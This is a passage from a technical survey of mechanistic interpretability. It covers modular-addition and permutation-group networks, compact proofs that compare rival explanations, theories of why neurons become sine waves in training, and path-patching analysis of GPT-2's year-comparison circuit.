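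The rest comes from uneven spacing. At frequency 12, the gaps average 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049, almost as irregular as they would be with random phases. But a sum over 116 equally weighted neurons with independent random phases would typically miss the integral by about 30% of the integral's average size, while the trained network misses by at most 5%. The widths and gaps must therefore compensate for one another. Yip and colleagues point out that errors from a crowded stretch of the circle partly cancel those from a sparse stretch next to it, but they do not know how to compute this effect efficiently.

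He and colleagues measured how evenly the phases were spread. For each group of neurons, they averaged cos(mφ) and sin(mφ) over the phases for m from 1 to 4, and all the averages were close to zero. The even values of m matter for the integral because |cos u| consists of waves at even frequencies. The averages determine how much of the unwanted waves remains after summing the neurons. Computing each average takes only one step per neuron, so a bound based on these averages could be considerably tighter than one based on slope.

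### What could carry over to other MLP layers

Yip and colleagues hope that parts of the derivation will work for other MLP layers, even where nobody can solve an integral exactly. They separate the input into a part that determines the answer (here a + b) and a part that does not (a − b), and write the pre-activation as a function of the first part times a function of the second. They then relabel the neurons, as in the step from t to u, so that changing a + b only shifts which neuron does what. They can then simplify the two parts independently.

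Replacing the sum with an integral requires arranging the neurons along a line or circle so that neighbours respond almost identically to every input. Each neuron's weight must also be roughly proportional to the gap around it. In modular addition, the phase provides this order. A layer whose neurons have unrelated functions may have no such order.

Finding the order here took a lot of work by hand, and Yip and colleagues say that the approach needs automated tools before it can be of practical use. Jason Gross, who worked on both projects, told Filan (2025), in *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the compact-proof measure includes the time needed to check a proof but not the time spent studying the network to find one.

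## Rival readings of group-operation networks, and a proof that compares them

Addition modulo p is an example of a group. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. One element, like 0 in addition, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element has an inverse that undoes it.

Permutations also form a group. Swapping the first two positions of ABC and then the last two gives BAC and then BCA. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB, so the order matters, unlike in addition. We write ab for doing b first and then a. Three objects have six permutations. Five objects have 120, which form the group S₅.

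Two teams trained the same kind of network to take two permutations from S₅ and output their composition, but they published different accounts of the algorithm it learned.

### Matrices that combine as the group does

We can write each permutation as a matrix. The matrix with rows (0 1 0), (1 0 0) and (0 0 1) turns the column (A, B, C) into (B, A, C), so it swaps the first two positions. The matrix with rows (1 0 0), (0 0 1) and (0 1 0) swaps the last two. Multiplying them, with the later swap on the left, gives the rows (0 1 0), (0 0 1) and (1 0 0), which turn (A, B, C) into (B, C, A), as before. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element of a group in this way, so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

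Permutation matrices all leave the column of ones unchanged, so we can remove that direction and get smaller matrices, 2-by-2 for three objects and 4-by-4 for five. These smaller matrices form the standard representation, which is irreducible, meaning that we can't split it any further. A simpler irreducible representation, the sign, is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. S₅ has seven irreducible representations in all.

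For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. For the frequency w = 2πk/p, ρ(a) has the rows (cos wa, −sin wa) and (sin wa, cos wa). Multiplying ρ(a) by ρ(b) gives the same identities the clock algorithm uses, so each key frequency is an irreducible representation.

### The MLP layer as a matrix multiplier

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that networks use the same algorithm for any group. The embeddings supply ρ(a) and ρ(b), the MLP layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and the output weights compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) for every answer c. This trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab. In the standard representation of S₅, the trace equals the number of objects that ab and c put in the same position, minus 1, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer one swap away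 scores 2.

Their main network has no attention, separate embeddings for a and b, and 128 ReLU neurons. The sign and standard representations together span only 17 of 120 possible directions, but they account for over 99.9% of each embedding matrix. The traces of these two representations also explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

The neurons also fall into clusters, with 7 for the sign representation, 119 for the standard representation and 2 that are always off. Deleting the ρ(ab) part of the standard neurons' activations raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from guessing. Deleting the ρ(a) and ρ(b) parts made no difference. Chughtai and colleagues found similar patterns in networks trained on six other groups. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the idea to multiplication modulo some composite numbers, which is not a group because some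 numbers have no inverse. In that case, the inputs split into separate classes, each with its own waves.

What this evidence leaves out is how ReLUs multiply matrices. Chughtai and colleagues worked it out only for the sign, where the matrices are single numbers s(a) and s(b), each 1 or −1:

|s(a) + s(b)| − |s(a) − s(b)| = 2 s(a) s(b)

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so four neurons are enough. For larger matrices, they suggested that networks do something similar, and gave a four-neuron formula for multiplying two entries that are each −1, 0 or 1. But multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 such products, or 256 neurons, and the network has only 119 available. Finding ρ(ab) in the activations doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices, because any network that gets the right answer has to compute something that depends on ab. This reading is at level 2 of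 the four-level scale, except for the sign.

### The MLP layer as a set of membership tests

Stander and colleagues repeated the setup and looked at the neurons' pre-activations. Each pre-activation is the sum of a number that depends on a and a number that depends on b. They noticed that these numbers took only a few distinct values, and that the permutations sharing a value formed a coset.

A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside the full one. For example, the 24 permutations that leave position 1 alone form a subgroup of S₅. One of its cosets is the set of 24 permutations that move the object in position 5 to position 1.

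Stander and colleagues give an example of a neuron that tests whether ab belongs to that coset. It assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to positions 1 to 5. Its pre-activation is the value of the position whose object a moves to position 1, minus the value of the position to which b moves object 5. If the two positions match, ab moves object 5 to position 1 and the pre-activation is zero.

| b moves object 5 to | a fills position 1 from | Pre-activation | After ReLU |
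|---|---|---|---|
| Position 4 | Position 4 | −2 − (−2) = 0 | 0 |
| Position 4 | Position 2 | 2 − (−2) = 4 | 4 |
| Position 2 | Position 4 | −2 − 2 = −4 | 0 |

When the neuron is on, object 5 is not in position 1, and the write weights favour answers consistent with that. The last row is a miss, because the positions differ but the neuron stays off. Stander and colleagues suggest that another neuron with the opposite signs can cover such cases. Tests for all 25 combinations of an object and a position are enough to identify any permutation.

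They trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the permutations of six objects. For the vast majority of neurons, the variance within cosets, summed over the cosets, was less than a millionth of the total variance. Deleting every neuron that failed a much looser version of this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. Some neurons used subgroups that don't fix a single position, such as a 20-element subgroup of S₅, which has six cosets.

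### Why the same network fits both

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the two mechanisms mutually inconsistent. The mechanisms differ in what the ReLUs do, but most of the evidence concerns the weights and logits on either side of the ReLUs, where both mechanisms predict almost the same thing.

If a network computes its logits by counting how many of the 25 tests ab and c both pass, it is counting the objects that ab and c send to the same position. This number is 1 more than the trace for the standard representation. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link, and conclude that the traces in the logits don't show that the network multiplies matrices.

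The input weights are just as ambiguous. One column of b's permutation matrix records the position to which b moves object 5. A neuron that assigns a value to each position therefore takes a weighted sum of that column's entries. If the values add up to zero, as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 do, the sum lies entirely within the standard representation.

Stander and colleagues also argued that some of their evidence counts against matrix multiplication. Nothing in that reading predicts that neurons should be constant on cosets. Neurons that test for the same coset had similar write weights, with an average correlation of 0.81, while neurons for cosets of related subgroups had a correlation of about zero. (Chughtai and colleagues had seen clusters of cosets in a plot of their embeddings, but weren't sure that they meant anything.)

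They then tested their own reading by intervening on the networks. The results matched their expectations, but Wu and colleagues later got the same pattern from networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group's only subgroups are the whole group and {0}, so there are no useful cosets to test for.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
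| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The interventions could have ruled out the coset reading, but passing them is weak evidence for it because networks that can't be using cosets also pass.

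### How the neurons fit together

Chughtai and colleagues had found that each neuron uses a single irreducible representation. Wu and colleagues then asked which combination of matrix entries each neuron reads. Their answer uses a ρ-set, which is a set of vectors that each matrix of the representation ρ permutes. For the standard representation of S₅, the smallest ρ-set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each position. They found the corners of a tetrahedron in the weights of networks trained on S₄, the permutations of four objects, and the corners of an icosahedron in the weights of networks trained on A₅, the 60 permutations of five objects that take an even number of swaps.

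Each neuron has two vectors u and v from the ρ-set, and all the neurons in a circuit share one more vector t. Up to scaling, the neuron computes

pre-activation = u · ρ(a)t − t · ρ(b)v

write weight for answer c = −u · ρ(c)v.

Each pair (u, v) has one or more neurons, whose total weight is the same for every pair. He, Wang and colleagues have since proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) that training leads to a similar structure within each neuron if the neurons square their inputs.

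For the standard representation of S₅, we can follow the computation without matrices. The dot products of t with the five vectors add up to zero, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. With these numbers, the pre-activation formula gives Stander and colleagues' example neuron. The write weight lowers the logit of every answer that passes the neuron's test, relative to the other answers.

Now consider a possible answer c. For each object, let p be the position to which b moves it, and let q be the position from which a would have to take it to put it where c does. Adding up all 25 neurons gives

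logit of c = constant − sum over the five objects of ReLU(t_q − t_p).

If c is the right answer, q equals p for every object, so nothing is subtracted. If c is wrong, q differs from p for some objects. Across the five objects, p and q each take every position exactly once, so the differences t_q − t_p add up to zero. If the five numbers in t are all different, at least one difference must be positive, so c scores lower than the right answer even when individual neurons miss the error.

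For example, suppose c is wrong only because it exchanges the two objects that b put in positions 2 and 4. The differences are then 4 and −4, and c scores 4 below the right answer. Exchanging the objects in positions 1 and 5 lowers the score by 8, and exchanging objects in neighbouring positions lowers it by 2. The traces are the same for all these mistakes, which may partly explain why they accounted for only 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

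The 120 scores are the same for every pair of inputs, and only their assignment to answers changes. This network therefore has no weak inputs like those of the pizza algorithm. The derivation also explains why replacing ReLU with the absolute value helps. The x/2 terms of the ReLUs add up to zero, so the replacement just doubles the useful |x|/2 terms.

Wu and colleagues prove that the correct answer scores highest for representations like the standard one, though not for all representations. Their account also explains why networks learn the standard representation of S₅ much more often than the other irreducible representation with 4-by-4 matrices, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The standard representation's smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, while the other's has 10 vectors and needs 100.

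The new account adds nothing to the old ones about a single neuron's input weights. Wu and colleagues prove that a function fits the new account's description of these weights if and only if it uses one irreducible representation and is constant on cosets. The new information is in the write weights, the shared t and the complete set of pairs, which make the sum correct.

### Putting the readings into proofs

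Wu and colleagues compared explanations by turning them into compact proofs. Their checking programs build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. The programs then compute the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds the others in the idealised network, and bound how much that network's logits can differ from the real network's. If the margin is larger than the maximum effect of that difference, the real network must also be right on that input.

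With ρ-sets, one run of the idealised network gives its lead for all 14,400 pairs of permutations, because the scores are always the same. The program for cosets averages each neuron's input weights over the cosets. But the coset reading doesn't specify the value that a neuron assigns to each coset, or most of the write weights, so the program has to use worst-case values for them.

Wu and colleagues don't describe a program for the matrix-multiplication reading. Writing one would be hard because that reading doesn't specify what the neurons do.

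The table gives averages over 100 networks trained on S₅.

| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, only the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% | not reported |

The measured speedup was only about threefold for a group of 120 elements, although the number of steps grows with the square of the group's size instead of its cube, which suggests a factor of 120. The measured times also leave out the search for the ρ-sets in each network, which was so unreliable that Wu and colleagues ran it several times per network and kept the best result.

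The average bound was 50.4%, but about half of the networks got a bound near 100%, and most of the others got zero. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the account. In some of these, t varied from neuron to neuron. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, so training had probably settled on a poor solution. In others, some of the pairs (u, v) were missing. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the modular-addition network approximates an integral.

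They also obtained useful bounds for some networks trained on the two smaller groups, but the account failed at least as often there.

| Group | Elements | Neurons | Networks that did not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₅ | 120 | 128 | 45% |
| S₄ | 24 | 64 | 48% |
| A₅ | 60 | 256 | 78% |

Missing pairs were more common in groups whose ρ-sets are large relative to the group's size. Wu and colleagues gave the A₅ networks more neurons partly to prevent missing pairs, but the extra neurons made little difference.

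The proofs compared the readings in a way that correlations and ablations had not. Those methods can show that a pattern is present and that the network needs it, and both older readings pass such tests because both describe real patterns. To guarantee accuracy, an explanation also has to account for how the neurons' outputs add up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs for evaluating any mechanistic explanation.

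The comparison does not refute the coset reading. Wu and colleagues wrote both programs, and they acknowledge that the coset program may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions. They regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of zero as only weak evidence against one. The failed bounds still helped them check their own ρ-set account. Every network they examined had the patterns that the two earlier teams had described, and it was only when the proofs failed that they discovered many of the networks did not fit the ρ-set account.

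## Theory of training: why these neurons become sine waves

The readings so far describe weights after training, but many other weights would solve the same tasks. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a network that does modular addition correctly for every pair with weights spread over many frequencies. Trained networks still end up with roughly one frequency per neuron. Several theories derive this from the training process and show which features of the task are responsible.

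### The largest margin for weights of a given size

A network's margin is the smallest amount, across all inputs, by which the right answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one. Larger weights give a larger margin, so a fair comparison is between networks whose weights have the same total size. Training with a penalty on large weights favours a large margin relative to that size. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the margin of the best network under it approaches the maximum possible for its weight size. Morwani and colleagues start from this known theorem and work out what maximum-margin networks look like.

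Their network is a single layer of squaring neurons without embeddings or biases, and the training data are all p² pairs. Each neuron has a weight u(a) for every first input, v(b) for every second input and w(c) for every answer. It adds (u(a) + v(b))² w(c) to the logit of c. To measure total size, they treat each neuron's 3p weights as one vector and add up the cubes of the vectors' lengths. If the layer has at least 4(p − 1) neurons (448 for p = 113), every maximum-margin network has these properties:

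- Each neuron's u, v and w are cosines of the same frequency and size.
- The phase of w is the sum of the phases of u and v, as in Gromov's formula.
- Every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

The single frequency comes from the cross term 2u(a)v(b) in the square. Averaged over all inputs and wrong answers, a neuron with aligned phases adds to the margin in proportion to Σₖ uₖvₖwₖ, where uₖ, vₖ and wₖ are the strengths of frequency k in its three lists. The size limit restricts the sum of the squares of these strengths. A neuron that uses one frequency, with strength 1 in each list, has a Σₖ uₖvₖwₖ of 1. If it splits the same sum of squares equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.707 and each product to 0.354, so Σₖ uₖvₖwₖ falls to 0.707.

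The proof also implies that all wrong answers get the same logit. The list of logits therefore has one high entry and the rest equal, so it contains every frequency, like the list 1, 0, 0, 0 in the introduction to Fourier transforms. This may explain why McCracken and colleagues' networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding used every frequency. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied has a learned embedding and only five key frequencies, so the theorem does not describe it.

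In experiments, squaring networks trained with this penalty came close to the predicted margin, and each neuron used almost only one frequency. In ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, one frequency typically held about 90% of the power in a neuron's input weights. Morwani and colleagues also prove a version for groups, in which each neuron uses a single irreducible representation. For S₅, this version requires at least 1,190 neurons, so it does not apply to the networks in the previous section, which had 128.

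These theorems describe the best weights that the penalty allows. They don't show that training finds them.

### Frequencies compete within each neuron

He et al. followed the training of squaring neurons that use the same weights for both inputs. At the start, the weights are so small that the network gives every answer a probability close to 1/p. While this holds, each neuron trains almost independently of the others, as does each frequency within a neuron.

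For one frequency in one neuron, let α be its strength in the input weights and β its strength in the write weights. Let φ and ψ be the phases on the two sides, and call D = 2φ − ψ the misalignment. Training in very small steps changes the strengths at the rates

α′ = 2pαβ cos D and β′ = pα² cos D,

and the phases at the rates

φ′ = −2pβ sin D and ψ′ = p(α²/β) sin D.

The phases turn until D is zero, which gives the doubled phase that Yip and colleagues found in trained transformers. D shrinks as α and β grow, because these equations keep α²β sin D constant. For example, if α and β start out equal and D starts at 90°, D falls to about 4° by the time β doubles. If D starts above 90°, cos D is negative, so the frequency gets weaker until D falls below 90°.

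After alignment, β grows at a rate proportional to β², so strong frequencies pull away from weak ones. Suppose two aligned frequencies start with strengths of 1.2 and 1, in some very small unit. When the stronger one reaches 120, the weaker one has reached only 5.7. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random initial weights determine which frequency wins. They prove that if all frequencies start with equal strength, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability.

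Wang and colleagues derived similar equations and found that a neuron grows only if one of its frequencies grows faster than weight decay shrinks it. In their experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew had fairly pure frequencies. They also compared the simplified equations with real training for 50 neurons and p = 7. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of these.

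### How the neurons cancel one another's errors

As in Gromov's construction, most of the unwanted waves from the neurons cancel if the phases at each frequency are evenly spread. The phases start out evenly spread because the random initial weights make every phase equally likely. Training preserves this spread in an infinitely wide layer, as He et al. prove.

The two waves that survive when both inputs share a phase become two false peaks once all frequencies are added up. The logit of c is then proportional to

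−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)[c = 2a] + (p/4)[c = 2b],

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. With p = 23, a = 3 and b = 5, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5. The false peaks at 6 and 10 score 4.75, and all other answers score −1. Since the right answer leads, making the weights larger brings its probability as close to 1 as we like.

To test how much variety the layer needs, He and colleagues set the weights of 128 neurons from their formula and limited the number of frequencies.

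| Frequencies used, out of 11 | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Evenly spread phases matter just as much. With all 11 frequencies but phases from only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from guessing.

### Learning one frequency at a time

The equations for competing frequencies hold only while the weights are small. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) describes the whole course of training as an alternation between two processes. At first, every neuron is dormant, meaning too small to affect the output noticeably. Each dormant neuron turns towards the weights whose output best matches the network's current error. Once a neuron grows enough to become active, the active neurons together reduce the loss as far as they can. The dormant neurons then turn towards the remaining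 error. As a result, the loss falls in sudden steps with plateaus in between.

For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represent each number a by the same list of p values, shifted by a positions. Given a and b, the network has to output the list shifted by a + b. They prove that dormant squaring neurons turn towards the strongest frequency in the list. Six neurons are enough to fit that frequency completely. It then drops out of the error, and dormant neurons turn towards the next strongest. In one experiment with p = 20, the list contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order.

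In the usual setup, each number has its own input, which corresponds to the list 1, 0, 0, and so on. This list contains every frequency equally, so the theory predicts no particular order. This is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' results, in which the key frequencies differed in each training run.

The evidence for this account is partly experimental. Kunin and colleagues' proof that the alternating description matches real training covers only a simpler kind of network. For addition, they also assume that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once.

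### How the task's symmetry produces repeated weights

The theories above use Fourier transforms because earlier work had found waves in trained networks. Wang and colleagues instead derive the waves from the training data. For a fixed a, the addition table maps each b to a + b, which is a shift by a. While the weights are small, the gradients depend on the data mainly through these shifts. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so each frequency can grow separately.

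The same reasoning predicts different patterns for different tasks. Bitwise XOR compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ, so a fixed a flips the same digits of every b. Flipping the last digit swaps neighbouring entries in a list indexed by b, which turns 1, −1, 1, −1 into −1, 1, −1, 1. Lists of this kind, called Hadamard patterns, either stay the same or change sign under any such flip. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on XOR for the numbers 0 to 63, one of these patterns dominated each neuron that grew.

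In their later work on groups, He and colleagues prove that, for any finite group, each neuron settles on one irreducible representation. The strength of a representation is now a matrix instead of a single number. Training reduces this matrix to rank one, so it equals a column multiplied by a row. For the standard representation of S₅, two lists of four numbers are therefore enough to specify the 4-by-4 matrix. The matrix for the write weights also becomes proportional to the product of the two input matrices.

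The neurons that Wu and colleagues described have exactly this form. Their input matrices are tuᵀ and −vtᵀ, where uᵀ is the vector u written as a row, and their write matrix is −vuᵀ. The product (−vtᵀ)(tuᵀ) equals −vuᵀ multiplied by the squared length of t, as the theorem requires. But the theorem applies to each neuron separately, so it does not explain why all the neurons in a circuit should share t. In some of the networks that Wu and colleagues could not explain, the neurons in a circuit had different vectors t.

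Symmetry also explains why the weights repeat across neurons. If we renumber the inputs by adding s to each and the answers by adding 2s, the addition table stays the same. In the weights, this renumbering shifts a neuron's input phase by some angle and its output phase by twice that angle, which turns it into another neuron of the same kind. Training on the full table therefore favors no particular phase, and from random initial weights it produces many shifted copies of the same pattern. One formula can then describe hundreds of neurons that differ only in frequency, phase and strength. Yip and colleagues relied on this repetition when they replaced a sum over neurons with an integral.

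### What the theorems assume

All of the main theorems are about squaring neurons trained on every possible input pair. They differ in other respects. (Cross-entropy is the loss used in earlier sections.)

| Theory | Loss | Initial weights | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues | Cross-entropy with a vanishing penalty on size | Any | The best possible weights |
| He and colleagues, addition | Cross-entropy | Small | Early training |
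| Kunin and colleagues | Squared error | Close to zero | The order of learning |
| He and colleagues, groups | Cross-entropy | Fixed length, with small outputs | The direction of each neuron's weights |

The theorem for groups also requires training the weights in two stages, first their directions and then their sizes. Its proof replaces the loss with an approximation guaranteed to be accurate only for a limited time, but the theorem's conclusion is about training that goes on forever.

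None of the theorems covers the transformers in earlier sections, which have ReLU neurons, attention and learned embeddings. Squared activations make proofs easier, but He and colleagues found that they often make training unstable because a few neurons outgrow the rest. Their ReLU neurons roughly kept a single frequency but picked up weaker waves at multiples of it, including three and five times that frequency in the input weights. A square wave contains these two multiples at 1/3 and 1/5 of the main wave's strength. In Swaroop's networks, whose input weights resemble square waves, the ratios reached 0.22 and 0.07.

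The theories also attribute the waves to the x² term of the nonlinear function, but tanh has no such term near zero. Yet Swaroop trained tanh networks that reached 99.6% accuracy on held-out pairs. Their output phases were close to the sum of the input phases, or to that sum plus half a turn. The networks' biases may explain this, because tanh(x + b) has an x² term for nonzero b. The sign of that term depends on b, which would produce both phase relations. The tanh network that Wang and colleagues found to generalise poorly had no biases.

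### A neuron that never becomes a wave

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves that training does not always drive a ReLU neuron to one frequency. The counterexample is a single neuron trained on the full addition table without weight decay, for any prime modulus of at least 5.

The neuron starts on for the pair (0, 0) and off for every other pair. Its write weights lower the logit of 0, which is the right answer for that pair, so training reduces the pre-activation until it reaches zero. The neuron is then off for every pair, so its gradient is zero and its weights stop changing. Its input weights are the same for every number except 0, so they contain all frequencies equally, with each of the 56 frequencies having 1/56 of the total for p = 113. Similar starting weights lead to similar results, so this happens with positive probability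 when the initial weights are random. In an appendix drafted with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, Memana adds a neuron that stays on but memorises a single pair.

The counterexample rules out a general theorem for ReLU neurons, but it only slightly weakens the readings of trained layers. Its starting weights are unusual, and a neuron that is always off doesn't affect the output. Weight decay would also shrink that neuron's weights to zero. A neuron that memorises one pair is a bigger problem, because it does affect the output and no sine wave describes it.

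### Waves before generalisation

Swaroop found that much of the structure is present before a network generalises. When ReLU networks trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 97 first reached 99% accuracy on those pairs, they got essentially none of the held-out pairs right. Replacing their weights with square input waves and cosine output waves, as in Swaroop's test with wrong labels, raised held-out accuracy to 85%. The same procedure applied to random weights gave only about 1 in 97, so the ideal waves alone do not explain the improvement, but they do remove irregularities that the real network still has. When the replacement kept the learned strengths and biases, accuracy fell from 67–86% to 37–63% across networks with different amounts of label noise.

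A similar experiment by He and colleagues suggests how neurons become sine waves. While the network memorises its training pairs, all the frequencies in a neuron grow, but at different speeds, and one begins to dominate. Weight decay later removes the others, and accuracy on new pairs rises.

The maximum margin concerns the end of training, so it does not easily explain waves that appear this early. But He and colleagues show that when the weights are small and the training data are complete, reducing the loss is nearly the same as increasing the average margin over all inputs and answers. This average also favours a single frequency in the proof by Morwani and colleagues. Training therefore favours pure waves from the start, at least for squaring neurons.

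## Interventions in GPT-2: how it picks a later year

The networks in the previous sections each learned a single mathematical task. GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, learned to predict ordinary text and was not trained specifically to compare numbers. But given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", its most likely next token is a number above 32. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) traces this ability to four MLP layers and then to individual neurons in one of them.

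They generated 10,000 such prompts using 120 nouns, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage". GPT-2 normally splits 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32", so the answer is a single token. (They left out years like 1700, which GPT-2 treats as one token.) Their main measure of success is

probability difference = P(years after the start year) − P(all other two-digit years).

For example, if 85% of the probability goes to later years and 5% to the others, the difference is 80%. GPT-2 averaged 81.7%, and its top choice was always a later year. The probabilities jump just after the start year and fall again after 15 to 20 years, perhaps because most wars and dynasties in the training text lasted no longer than that.

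A network that always output 99 would get a perfect probability difference. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how much more probability GPT-2 gives to the year just after the start year than to the year just before it. This gap averaged 6 percentage points, so the output depends on the start year.

### Changing one path at a time

To find out what an MLP layer contributes, one can replace its output with its output on a different prompt. This also changes the input to every later layer, so the result mixes the layer's direct effect on the logits with its indirect effects through those layers. Path patching separates the two by replacing activations only along chosen connections.

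Hanna and colleagues took the replacement activations from the same prompts with the start year's last two digits changed to 01. To measure the direct effect of MLP layer 10 (GPT-2's layers are numbered from 0 to 11), we run the network on the 1732 prompt, but the logits receive layer 10's output for 1701. Layer 11 still receives the original output. If layer 10 normally raises the logits of years after 32, it now raises those of years after 01, including wrong answers such as 15, and the probability difference falls.

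Hanna and colleagues tested all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in this way. MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 (head 1 of layer 9) had the largest direct effects. These effects occur at the last token, "17", and an MLP layer receives input only from its own position, so attention has to bring the start year there. Working backwards, they found that MLP layer 11 relies mainly on the three MLP layers before it, and MLP layer 10 on MLP layers 8 and 9. MLP layer 9 relies on MLP layer 8 and head 9.1, while MLP layer 8 relies on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

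These seven heads, four MLP layers and their connections are called a circuit. To test it, Hanna and colleagues gave the network the 01 prompt everywhere except along the circuit's connections. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the original, so the circuit is nearly sufficient for the task. When they gave only the circuit the 01 prompt, the difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the network gave wrong answers more total probability than correct ones. The circuit is therefore also necessary for the task.

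### What attention supplies and what the MLP layers add

The heads attend from the last token to the start year. Hanna and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix, a technique called the logit lens, to see which tokens' logits it raises. The heads raised the start year's logit more than any other token's. This alone would push the model towards a wrong answer, so a later part of the model must turn "32" into "more than 32".

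The same technique gives a different pattern for each MLP layer. The table also shows how much performance fell when Hanna and colleagues patched a layer's direct effect on the logits or its effect through later MLP layers.

| MLP layer | Pattern in its output | Loss from direct effect | Loss from indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Singles out the start year | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Raises the years after it | 28% | 32% |
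| 10 | Raises the years after it | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Raises roughly the next 50 years | not reported | none possible |

Layer 8 mostly prepares the input for the later layers, and layers 9 to 11 do the comparison in stages. Layer 11 also seems to limit how long the event can last.

### Partial patterns that add up

Hanna and colleagues then patched the direct effect of each of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 separately. Most made almost no difference. For the ones that did, they worked out the effect on every possible end year. If the start year is s, neuron i contributes to the logit of the end year y

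aᵢ(s) × (U_y · wᵢ),

where aᵢ(s) is the neuron's activation, wᵢ is its write vector, and U_y is the row of the unembedding matrix for y. (This ignores the final layer normalisation, but patching the neurons' direct effects gave the same patterns.) The second factor is a virtual weight, but the activation has to be measured.

The formula shows why no single neuron can compute "greater than". A neuron always adds the same pattern across the end years, and the start year only changes how strongly it does so. For example, the fourth most important neuron raises late years whatever the start year. The tenth lowers all years, but only when the start year is in roughly the last ten years of the century. The third does nothing for start years between about 10 and 50 and adds a distinct pattern for the others.

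Three neurons are enough to show how such patterns can combine. The numbers below are invented for illustration and don't come from GPT-2.

| Neuron | Activation for start years 20, 50, 80 | Effect on end years 10, 30, 60, 90 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | −3, −1, 1, 3 |
| B | 2, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 0, −1 |
| C | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, −1, 1 |

For the start year 20, neuron A gives the end year 30 a score of −1, which is wrong because 30 is later. Neuron B adds 2 × 1, so the total is 1. For the start year 80, A gives 60 a score of 1, and C corrects it to −1. The totals are:

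| Start year | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 80 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 5 |

Every later year has a positive score and every earlier one a negative score, although none of the three neurons does this alone.

In GPT-2, the ten most important neurons in layer 10 add up to a rough version of this table, and the top 100 or 200 give a much sharper one. This is about what we should expect. To give all later years one score and all other years a lower one, the layer would need a different step pattern for each start year from 02 to 98. Each neuron adds only one fixed pattern, so this would take at least 97 neurons, though an approximation can use fewer.

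### Where the explanation stops

The neuron analysis doesn't explain why a neuron is active for some start years and not others. That would require working out how the neuron's read vector responds to the vector that attention and the earlier layers produce. Hanna and colleagues say they "cannot provide a conclusive answer" to how the MLP layers compute "greater than".

A plot of the input to the MLP layers, in the two directions along which it varies most, showed the start years in order along a curve. The outputs of the relevant heads showed the same order, while those of an irrelevant head did not. The neurons might use the year's position on this curve, much as neurons in the modular-addition networks use positions on a circle, but the plots alone do not show this.

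The interventions didn't support this. Removing the two directions had little effect on performance. Hanna and colleagues also removed everything about the start year that a linear readout could recover from the heads' outputs, and the probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%. They call this a slight drop, though it is about a fifth of the original difference. But most of the ability remained, so the ordered directions can't be the whole explanation.

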